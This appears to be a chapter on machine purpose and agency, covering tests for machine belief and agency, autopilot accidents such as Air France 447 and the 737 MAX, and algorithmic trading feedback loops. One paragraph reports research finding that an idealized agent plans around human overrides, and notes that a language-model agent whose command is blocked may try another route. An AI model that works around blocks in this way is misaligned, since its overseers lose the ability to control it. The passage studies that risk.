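Taylor's and Jonas's objections leave open whether feedback is at least necessary for purpose. In 1959 Israel Scheffler raised a difficulty that also bears on this question, which is that a searcher can seek something that does not exist. Explorers spent years looking for El Dorado, a legendary golden city in South America, and their travels were as purposeful as any. But the city did not exist, so it could not send them signals, and they could not reach a definite correlation in space with it.

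The same difficulty arises for a torpedo that circles until its sensor detects a ship. While no ship is in range, the torpedo receives no signal from a target, so its circling would not count as feedback behavior. If a ship then came within range, the torpedo would acquire a purpose at that moment, although neither its design nor its search had changed.

The natural reply is that the goal is inside the searcher. *The Things We Do*, a book about purposeful behavior, uses the example of a car's cruise control, in which the driver presses a button at, say, 65 miles per hour and that speed becomes the system's goal. On a hill too steep for the engine, the car may never regain 65, but the control still has a stored value to compare with the car's speed. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* applies a similar idea to people. Someone looking for misplaced car keys knows what he wants, and past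 experience guides him, not the future event of finding them. The idea is older than cybernetics. Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation, and an expectation can exist without its object. Taylor pointed out that Perry's 1917 paper had already discussed a thesis almost identical to Rosenblueth and Wiener's, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

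This reply defends the feedback account against Scheffler's objection, but it abandons the 1943 method, because a stored value is part of a machine's internal organization, which the behavioristic method leaves out. An observer can sometimes infer the value from outside, by disturbing a car's speed and noting the speed at which it settles. The torpedo in an empty sea gives an observer little evidence, because the same circles would be consistent with a search for a warship, a submarine or a decoy. Powers (1978) made a related complaint in psychology in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*. He listed four blunders that had delayed the revolution cybernetics once seemed to promise, including the failure to describe control from the behaving system's point of view.

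A machine whose goal is a stored description can also act on a target that does not exist. If an airliner's radar track happens to match a missile battery's description of a threat, the battery may fire at the airliner as if it were an attacker, and the missile will correct its course accurately on the way.

Even when the goal is inside the searcher, feedback accounts for only part of a search. A thermostat can measure how far the room is from 65 °F, and a torpedo that has found its ship can measure how far off course it is. Someone who opens a drawer and doesn't find his keys learns that they aren't there, but usually not whether he is getting closer, so he has no error to reduce step by step. Feedback guides his hand to the next drawer, but he needs something else to choose that drawer, such as a memory of where he usually leaves his keys.

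## Tests for whether a machine has beliefs, goals or agency

A person who opens a drawer to look for his keys believes they may be in it, so if some machines have purposes, some may also have beliefs. Since the 1970s, several writers have proposed ways to tell which ones do. Four tests now in use give conflicting answers about the same machines. They concern whether it is useful to describe a machine as believing and wanting things, whether it would adapt if its actions had different effects, how it scores on a set of graded traits, and whether it meets the European Union's legal definition of an AI system.

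Three machines show where the tests disagree. The first is a household thermostat set to 65 °F. The second is a program trained to play the board game Go, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, after training has ended and the numbers that encode its policy are fixed. The third is a language-model agent. Its numbers are usually fixed too, but it works from a growing text that includes its instructions, past commands and their results.

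### Is it useful to say that the machine believes something?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat, one for each of its states: the room is too cold, the room is too hot, and the room is OK. He also ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

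McCarthy wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*, and listed criteria for a good choice of *B*. The beliefs should mostly be consistent, come from observation or from earlier beliefs, and lead to actions that serve the machine's goals. An assignment with fewer beliefs is better if it explains the behavior equally well, so stones are assigned none. The sentences belong to the observer's language, and the machine need not contain them. For example, the simplest thermostat contains no number for the temperature. *The Road to Wanting*, on the AI-risk website If Anyone Builds It, describes how two welded strips of different metals can bend with the heat until they trip a switch.

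McCarthy admitted that he chose the thermostat partly as a provocation, and that talking about its beliefs adds little to our understanding of it. He thought such talk was most useful for machines whose structure is poorly known. His example was a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it will not run someone's job, perhaps it "believes" that the job has just run or that the user's quota is exhausted. A technician can often check these guesses while knowing little about the code. Even a complete program listing may not help much, since simulating the program and its surroundings could be a billion times too slow.

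AlphaGo and the language-model agent do better than the thermostat on this test. DeepMind's engineers can print every number in AlphaGo, but they can guess its next move more easily by assuming it is trying to save the stones in the corner. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

People take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance when they assume that a thing is rational, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. *Dennett's Ark*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, contrasts this with the physical stance people take toward the weather and the design stance they take toward a computer. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett extends the intentional stance to thermostats, but points out that a thermostat's beliefs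 are hardly about rooms, because the same device could regulate a tank of water. Adding sensors and ways of acting reduces the number of surroundings that would fit the device, but Dennett finds no point at which it suddenly starts to represent the world.

John McCarthy said that thermostats have beliefs, which the philosopher John Searle thought emptied the word "belief" of meaning. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three: that it is too hot, too cold or just right. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) argues that a theory of mind has to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats, and that it cannot do so if the piece of metal on the wall has beliefs in the same sense as people do. McCarthy replied that he did not mean all machinery. He thought it appropriate to speak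 of a machine's beliefs only where that is the best way to express what someone knows, as when an adult tells a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is hot.

This reply shows that attributing beliefs can be useful, but it doesn't answer Searle's main point. The best way to express someone's knowledge depends on that person. The child needs the thermostat's "belief" to predict what it will do, whereas an engineer doesn't. Because the test gives them different answers about the same device, it can't establish what a belief is.

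*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a standard that depends less on the observer. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases, so "it wants food" describes a pattern that the chemistry misses. Saying that a thermostat "wants warmth" adds nothing, because one mechanism explains every time it switches the furnace on or off. A language-model agent comes closer to the animal if it tries to book a flight on a website, then through an airline's programming interface, then by email.

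McCarthy expected that two very different sets of beliefs would rarely fit a system equally well, much as two solutions rarely fit one cryptogram. But Levine reports that, without further assumptions, many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world are consistent with the same behavior. If the study has fallen to 58 °F, the thermostat that shares a wall with the ovens might want 65 °F and wrongly believe the study is that warm, or it might know the true temperature and want 58 °F. Anyone who looks behind the wall can rule out the second explanation. If nobody can read a system's internals, the ambiguity may remain. The difference matters for repair because better information corrects a false belief but not an unwanted goal.

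### Would the machine adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that depends less on what an observer finds useful. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may block a water pipe perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

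Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, and because of ice it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters change *q* to 0.1 and the mouse can learn of this over repeated trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. It will also switch if the experimenters leave the cheese alone and change *p* to 0.25, so that the ice usually reverses its choice.

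The experimenters can find out which of these things the mouse wants for its own sake. If they make the cheese arrive wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. In principle, a series of such interventions can identify both an agent's decisions and its objectives.

Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. At 64 °F the thermostat calls for heat, and the room gets colder. The thermostat keeps calling because the room never reaches 66 °F, the temperature at which it stops. It fails the test because its rule hasn't changed. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. This result fits Jonas's remark that a torpedo misses our goal and not its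 own.

The Go program gets the same two results. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy if moves had different effects. The frozen policy generally does not count as one. If a fault put every stone one point to the left of where the program chose to place it, the program would choose a good next move from the resulting position, but it would never learn to correct for the fault by choosing one point to the right.

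A language-model agent is harder to classify. Suppose a command that used to copy files now deletes them. The agent runs it, lists the folder, finds a file missing and uses another command from then on. Its user could also warn it of the change in a sentence, as Kenton and colleagues say one can do with a human. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the 2022 definition and credits language models with "contextual" adaptation, in which the model adjusts to the conversation while its internal numbers stay fixed.

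Whether this is a new policy depends on what counts as a trial. If each command is a trial, the agent passes because it changes its behavior between trials, as the mouse does. If each whole task is a trial and the agent starts every task with no notes from the last, it repeats the same mistake and fails, like the Go program. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables a model includes. For example, a common kind of learning program, in which an "actor" chooses moves and a "critic" rates them, counts as two agents in a detailed model but one in a coarser model. The single command seems the better unit for someone supervising an agent during a task, because the agent can do harm before the task ends. By that measure the agent passes, but only for changes it can observe or is told about.

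A thermostat could also pass the test if an engineer added a rule that reverses its output when the room cools for an hour while the heat is on. It would then cope with the rewired heater, but not with a humidifier installed in the heater's place. The range of changes a system can cope with is therefore more informative than a single pass. Levine adds that a system would need a world model to keep succeeding across many such rewirings.

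Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set a more demanding standard. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare actions and reliably take the best one. Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus when the chance of rain is 0.8. If exercise is worth 5 and getting wet is worth −10, walking has an expected value of 0.8 × (5 − 10) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so the bus is better if its expected value is higher than −3. They deliberately exclude thermostats. AlphaGo arguably meets the standard within its game because it looks ahead through possible moves and compares the results, even though it fails the adaptation test.

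### Scores in place of a verdict

Miehling and colleagues grade systems on three traits: how they generate actions, how they model the outcomes of those actions, and how they adapt. A thermostat gets "reactive" for the first and "none" for the other two, while a large language model gets "stateful", "association" and "contextual". A self-driving car ranks above the language model on outcomes because it models what steering and braking will do, whereas they credit the language model only with correlations between prompts and responses. They grade the language model by itself, but argue that interaction with tools and other agents can make the whole system more capable.

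One account describes agency as a spectrum but excludes the thermostat because it cannot adapt. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) also treats agency as a matter of degree, but only above a minimum. To count as an agent at all, a system must have some perception, intent, judgment of what matters, constraint and feedback. The thermostat has perception and feedback, but nothing in it weighs one concern against another.

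Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score systems from 0 to 5 on four traits. They do not score a thermostat, but applying their definitions to one gives an odd result.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat (scored here from their definitions) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 model | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Efficacy combines how much a system can change with where it acts. A system with minor effects gets a 3 if it acts on the physical world without a human intermediary, so the thermostat ties with Claude and beats AlphaGo, which acts only on a Go board. The thermostat's autonomy score is also open to dispute. It gets a 1 because it automates a single task, but someone who counted only that task could give it a 5 because it needs no oversight. The thermostat's total score is one point below AlphaGo's. Comparing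 the systems trait by trait is more informative than comparing totals, and it shows that Claude differs from AlphaGo in goals, efficacy and generality but not in autonomy.

Levine, who also thinks agency comes in degrees, asks what increases between a thermostat, a chess engine and a person. Until someone has a definition, he suggests measuring a system's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks the system completes about half the time. This reached about sixteen hours on software tasks in May 2026. It measures performance and doesn't explain what a goal or a belief is.

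### Does the machine infer, or only execute rules?

Legislators need a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the act's preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, but they do not bind the courts.

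An ordinary thermostat falls outside the act's definition because people wrote its thresholds. The Go program falls inside it because it learned from data how to choose moves, and a language-model agent falls inside for the same reason. The Go program no longer learns, but under the act a system "may" adapt and doesn't have to. The guidelines exclude a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and rates positions with a formula that people wrote. By Adlam and colleagues' standard, that program would be much like AlphaGo, since both compare the consequences of their moves.

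Legal classification therefore depends largely on where a rule came from. Lambert's imaginary thermostat, which learns by trial and error to switch on below 70 °F, ends up with the same rule an engineer would have written. Under the wording of Article 3(1), the learned version could count as an AI system and the written one does not, though the guidelines also exclude some very simple prediction systems and might exclude both. Origin isn't always decisive, since the guidelines include early medical expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that human experts supplied. Drawing a conclusion from human-written rules is hard to distinguish from executing them.

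The definition determines which products the act can regulate, and readers should not expect a theory of agency from it. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover a missile battery, regardless of how the battery selects targets.

| Test | Thermostat | Trained Go program | Language-model agent | Where the line falls | Scale or boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
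| Useful description | Adds little | Useful | Useful | Where the mechanism no longer gives an easy prediction | Scale |
| Adaptation | Fails alone, passes with its designers | Generally fails alone, passes with its training | Passes for changes it can detect during a task | Where new effects lead to a new policy | Boundary, which moves with the choice of variables |
| Graded profile | Low on most traits | High on few | Higher on most | Nowhere, unless the researchers add a minimum | Scale |
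| EU law | Outside | Inside | Inside | Between inferring and executing human-written rules | Boundary |

Some of the disagreement comes from the form of the tests. If a test uses a scale, any two machines will differ in degree, but if it uses a boundary, some will differ in kind. These differences follow from the test's design, so neither result by itself supports or refutes the continuum argument.

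The adaptation test bears most directly on containment. Kenton and colleagues analyze a system in which a human can override an agent's decisions. They find that an agent pursuing its objective as well as it can will generally account for the override when choosing its policy, because the override changes the results of its decisions. The agent in this analysis is idealized, but the finding shows one way older methods of control could fail. If a thermostat's owner disconnects the furnace, the thermostat keeps signaling for heat and the furnace stays off. A language-model agent that finds one command blocked may try another, using the same ability that lets it recover when a command stops working as expected.

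## Autopilots and automatic flight control

Once a pilot switches an autopilot off, it stays off. Being able to switch it off has not always prevented an accident, because the crew also has to work out what has gone wrong and then fly the aircraft without help.

### From Sperry's gyroscopes to layers of control

In 1914 Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic stabilizer to judges near Paris by flying past them with his hands in the air while his mechanic stood on a wing. A spinning gyroscope keeps its orientation when the aircraft around it tilts. The stabilizer used the angle between the two as the error and moved the control surfaces until the aircraft was level again. It held the aircraft's attitude (its tilt in pitch and roll), but not its height or course.

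Modern autopilots add outer loops around one like Sperry's. Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet below its assigned altitude. An outer loop converts this error into a command to raise the nose by, say, 1 degree. An inner loop compares the actual nose angle with the command and moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, until the two match. The outer loop reduces the commanded angle as the aircraft climbs. Another outer loop similarly converts a course error into a command for a bank angle. Ships with steering engines had a similar arrangement, in which the helmsman chose a rudder angle and the engine moved the rudder to match it.

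Some outer loops exclude each other. For example, an aircraft can't hold its altitude and climb at 1,000 feet a minute at the same time. Mode logic determines which loops are active. Pilots select most modes on a panel, but the computers also change modes by themselves under preset conditions. Pilots therefore need to know the current mode to predict what the aircraft will do.

The Airbus A330 also has computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, and these keep working when the autopilot is off. The French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) describes them in detail. A pilot who pulls the stick back is requesting a certain load factor, which is roughly how hard the aircraft curves upward, rather than a particular elevator angle. The computers then move the surfaces to produce that load factor.

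The same computers enforce limits that override the pilot. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Lift grows with this angle up to a point, beyond which it falls and the wing stalls. Under the computers' usual rules, called normal law, the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. But the limits depend on reliable measurements, so if the computers reject too many readings, they switch to alternate law, which has fewer limits, or to direct law, which has none and lets the stick set the control surfaces directly.

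### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. It measured airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense air pressure. The flight control computers normally used the middle value of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the others, the computers dropped it and averaged the remaining two. If those two also disagreed, the computers dropped both and changed to alternate law. This procedure works well when one probe is bad, but it cannot determine the correct speed when several fail together. That night ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and all three speed displays in the cockpit were wrong for a time.

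At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots were at the controls. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying pulled back on the stick, and within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up, compared with about 2.5 in cruise. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speed readings and the aircraft was in alternate law, a control mode in which it could stall.

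The pilot not flying noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and lost about 50 knots. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled up again. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then fell. By the time the captain returned, it was losing about 10,000 feet a minute and its angle of attack was above 40 degrees.

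The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds. To prevent false alarms, the system discards the angle of attack, which it needs to give a stall warning, when the measured speed is below 60 knots. Shortly afterward the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which is the correct response to a stall. The readings became valid again and the warning came back. Guidance bars on the displays also vanished and reappeared in different modes, and the BEA thinks the crew probably did not notice the mode changes. The left speed display had been wrong for only 29 seconds, and the right one for at most 61. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

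Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines had already reported sixteen incidents on A330s and the related A340 in which water or ice had possibly blocked at least two probes. Airbus concluded each time that the systems had operated as designed. It kept the failure in the "major" category, which did not require it to notify the regulator, on the grounds that crews had a training program for it. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, learned of two cases in September 2008 because an airline director had written to the French authorities. In March 2009, EASA decided not to make a newer probe mandatory.

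Air France had chosen to fit the newer probe anyway. It modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off, and finished its fleet by 11 June. If the airline had waited for a full explanation of the crash, the replacement would have come much later, because searchers did not recover the flight recorders for 23 months.

### Qantas 72

Flight 447's limits were gone when the crew needed them. Eight months earlier, another A330, Qantas flight 72, had almost the opposite problem, because its computers acted against a stall that was not happening. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, traces the accident to one of the three units that supplied flight data. On 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet off Western Australia, this unit began to send false values in short spikes, probably by attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another.

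The flight control computers had a filter for such errors. They compared three values of the angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two jumped, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could pass the filter.

About two minutes after the spikes began, the computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, twelve of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The autopilot had disconnected before either pitch-down, so the pilots could not have prevented them by switching it off. They brought the aircraft back to its altitude, recognized that it might pitch down again, and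 landed at nearby Learmonth about 50 minutes after the first drop.

Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw in the filter. Engineers could hardly have discovered it from routine flying, because this was the only upset it was known to have caused in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The same data unit had sent spikes in 2006, and a unit on another Qantas A330 did so in December 2008, both times without an upset. Airbus gave crews a procedure for this fault and later redesigned the filter to stop the computers from acting on the spikes, whatever caused them. Nobody established what had set them off, though a high-energy particle from the atmosphere remained a possibility.

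### The two 737 MAX crashes

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose when the angle of attack appeared too high. The A330's computers compared three angle-of-attack values, but MCAS relied on a single sensor, according to Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, an Associated Press story on the Indonesian investigation.

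In a working control loop, the measured angle falls as the nose comes down, and the correction ends. A sensor that reads far too high still reports a dangerous angle after the nose has dropped, so MCAS lowers the nose again. The pilots pull back to raise the nose, and MCAS repeats its command. This differs from the growing swings caused by too much delay in a loop, because the reading is false from the start.

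On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to Bellamy (2019), Indonesian investigators listed several causes: a misaligned sensor, poor reporting and training of pilots, flaws in the design of MCAS, and a breakdown in the oversight of its certification. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022) quotes Ethiopia's transport minister as saying that the left sensor failed immediately after takeoff and MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down.

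In the four months between the crashes, Boeing and the regulators had relied on pilots to deal with the fault. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that MCAS was largely unknown before the first crash. In the following weeks, Boeing and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decided that airlines needed to know about it. Regulators, including Ethiopia's, then ordered airlines to give their pilots Boeing's instructions on how to respond, but did not require formal training. The aircraft kept flying with the same software, which still depended on one sensor.

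Investigators still disagree about how much the crew contributed to the second crash. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* notes that the Ethiopian investigators named MCAS activation as the sole probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) replied that the crew could have recovered the aircraft using existing procedures. It also said that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor, and that Boeing had sent all operators information on MCAS four months before the crash. BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian investigators that MCAS contributed, but wanted more analysis of the crew's actions before it activated.

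Even if the NTSB is right about what a crew could have done, the instructions were a weak way to correct the other aircraft, because they worked only if each crew recognized the fault and responded correctly within minutes. In its report on flight 447, the BEA had already criticized safety models that always assume a crew will control the aircraft and diagnose the problem quickly.

After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX, a safeguard that did not depend on pilots. China's regulator banned it from flying on 11 March, the day after the crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March. A grounding works like a circuit breaker that people operate, since regulators can impose one before they fully understand the fault. It is also easy to enforce, because every airliner is registered and needs an airport. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, while Boeing and the regulators changed the aircraft.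 Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* describes Boeing's redesign of how MCAS uses the sensors. The revised software compares two of them before it acts.

| | Air France 447 | Qantas 72 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 11 seconds for the lost speeds; the crew never recognized the stall | Warnings two minutes before the first drop, many of them spurious | MCAS was largely unknown to pilots before the first crash |
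| Time to stop | Speeds returned within about a minute, but the crew never regained control | Each drop lasted seconds; the faulty unit kept sending spikes | Neither crew stopped it |
| Harm | 228 deaths | 119 or more injuries | 346 deaths |
| Other copies | Air France replaced its probes within days; earlier incidents had not led to a mandatory change | A crew procedure, then a redesigned filter | Instructions after the first crash, a grounding after the second |

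The last row matters most for later flights. The fault behind flight 447 had appeared in earlier incidents, the unit on flight 72 had already malfunctioned in 2006, and the first MAX crash was a warning before the second. Aviation's reporting system gave people a chance to correct other aircraft early, but someone still had to judge an incident serious enough to act on.

### Bainbridge's ironies

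Crews often have to take over from an autopilot when conditions are most difficult. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can expand the problems of human operators that designers hoped to remove. She was writing about industrial processes, but the argument also applies to aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the system and deal with abnormal conditions. The operator's skill declines because he or she rarely performs the task by hand. But the operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge concluded that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial.

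The crew of flight 447 shows that pilots can have many flying hours but little relevant practice. The copilot in the left seat had 6,547 flying hours, but in the previous six months he had flown 204 hours and made only nine landings. Neither copilot had trained in flight for manual handling or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practiced for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but at low altitude, and Air France pilots told the BEA that this exercise involved little or no surprise. After the accident, the airline added simulator sessions at high altitude and in alternate law.

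The MAX crashes fit the argument less well. The Lion Air crew's main disadvantage was that nobody had told them how to respond to MCAS, and more hand flying would not have taught them that. Takeovers can also go well. The ATSB judged the Qantas 72 crew's response timely and appropriate.

Bainbridge's argument also does not show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. An autopilot could prevent many ordinary errors and still leave crews badly prepared for a few rare ones. Comparing the two effects would require knowing how often each occurs.

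### What the accident rate can show

Flying is now very safe. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. That is 1.32 per million, down from 1.42 in 2024 but above the average of 1.27 for the five years to 2025. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, eight fatal accidents killed 394 people in 2025. Two crashes caused many of those deaths, so the death toll rose even though the accident rate fell. None of the accidents involved a loss of control in flight, the category that includes flight 447.

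These figures do not show how much of the safety comes from automation. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* lists ground damage, tail strikes, landing-gear events and runway excursions as the most common accidents in 2025, and autopilots have little to do with damage at the gate. Engines, weather radar, air traffic control and pilot training also improved over the decades in which automation spread. Nearly all airliners have autopilots, so there is no comparable fleet without them.

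The rate also leaves out most cases where people rescued a failing system. If a crew loses its airspeed readings but lands without damage or injury, the event counts as an incident, not an accident. The figures therefore describe the safety of aircraft, crews, maintenance and regulators working together. Anyone using this record as evidence about other automatic systems has to ask whether those systems have similar support. AVweb reports that IATA is concerned about delays in accident investigations, so some of that support may be weakening in aviation.

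### Learned components in flight control

The computers on these aircraft followed rules that engineers had written, though in the 1960s the X-15 rocket plane had a controller that adjusted its own gains. Regulators are now working out how to certify components that learn their rules from data. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it prepares for Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work together with a person. The proposal sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which defines the task, links the work to the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

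The early uses are mostly for perception. Slides from November 2025 on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, list the visual detection of other aircraft, runways and obstacles. An error in any of these could still lead to a bad maneuver, as the false angle-of-attack readings did.

In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA sets out the evidence it expects from developers. They must state the conditions in which a system is meant to work and show that it performs safely and reliably there. They must also test its robustness, monitor its performance, keep control of its versions, and check how they collected, selected and labeled their data. The data partly define what a learned component should do, as written requirements do for ordinary software.

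Some in the industry doubt that such evidence is enough. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, which objects to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write that machine learning can address problems conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as perception in poor visibility. But they think manufacturers and regulators have questions to settle before learned components enter safety-critical systems.

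Written rules can also fail, as the A330's filter did. But with the recordings from flight 72, investigators could trace the failure to the 1.2-second interval, and Airbus could rewrite the rule that contained it. If a learned component made a similar error, engineers might reproduce it and retrain the component without finding a rule to rewrite. They would then have to test the retrained version across its whole range of conditions, because retraining could have introduced new errors.

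## Algorithmic trading

An autopilot's commands move one aircraft, but a trading algorithm's orders change the prices and volumes that other firms' algorithms measure. Several programs can therefore form a feedback loop that nobody designed, and testing each program separately would not reveal it.

### What a trading algorithm decides

A trading algorithm receives data from exchanges, such as recent prices, trading volume and standing offers to buy or sell, and tracks its own purchases and sales. It uses this information to calculate the price and size of its next order, when to send it and which exchange to send it to.

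An execution algorithm carries out a large trade that a person has already decided on, usually by splitting it into small pieces. A market-making program offers to buy and to sell throughout the day and profits from the gap between the two prices. An arbitrage program looks for nearly identical assets at different prices. For example, if futures contracts on a share index become cheaper than the shares themselves, it buys the contracts and sells the shares, which passes a fall in price from the futures market to the stock market.

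Suppose an execution algorithm sells 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. The rule treats high volume as a sign that many buyers are available. But volume also rises when other programs buy the algorithm's contracts and trade them back and forth. Let *B* be the volume that would occur anyway each minute, and let *n* be the number of times each of the algorithm's contracts changes hands, counting the first sale. The algorithm's sales *S* then follow

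$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,(B + nS_t)$$

If *B* is 10,000 and each contract changes hands once (*n* = 1), sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. If each changes hands six times (*n* = 6), they settle at about 1,960. Once *n* exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, sales grow every minute until the algorithm has nothing left to sell. In a real market *n* would vary from minute to minute, but the example shows why nobody can judge the rule's safety from its code alone, because *n* depends on other firms' programs.

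### Portfolio insurance in 1987

Trading rules could form feedback loops before computers placed most orders. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. Many big funds were using portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares as prices fall to keep the fund's total value above a chosen floor. Computers calculated the sales, but people often carried them out, mostly by selling index futures.

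In a simplified version of the rule, a fund worth $100 million sets a floor of $90 million and holds shares worth five times the difference, or $50 million. If share prices fall 4 percent, the fund loses $2 million. The difference is now $8 million, so the fund should hold $40 million in shares. It still has $48 million, so it must sell $8 million, a sixth of its shares. This is sensible for one fund, but if many funds do it at once, their sales push prices down further and the rule requires them all to sell again. Engineers call this positive feedback, because the response increases the change that caused it.

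After a two-month investigation of the October 1987 crash, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by former senator Nicholas Brady, concluded that an initial decline had led institutions using portfolio insurance, and a few mutual funds that had to repay investors, to sell mechanically regardless of price. *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), by Congress's investigative office, the GAO, instead attributed the crash to a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. The two accounts are compatible, since a selling rule can deepen a fall that began for other reasons.

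### The Flash Crash

By 2010, programs also placed the orders. On the afternoon of 6 May that year, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and securities.

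At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The group's algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). The group had previously taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that factored in price and time.

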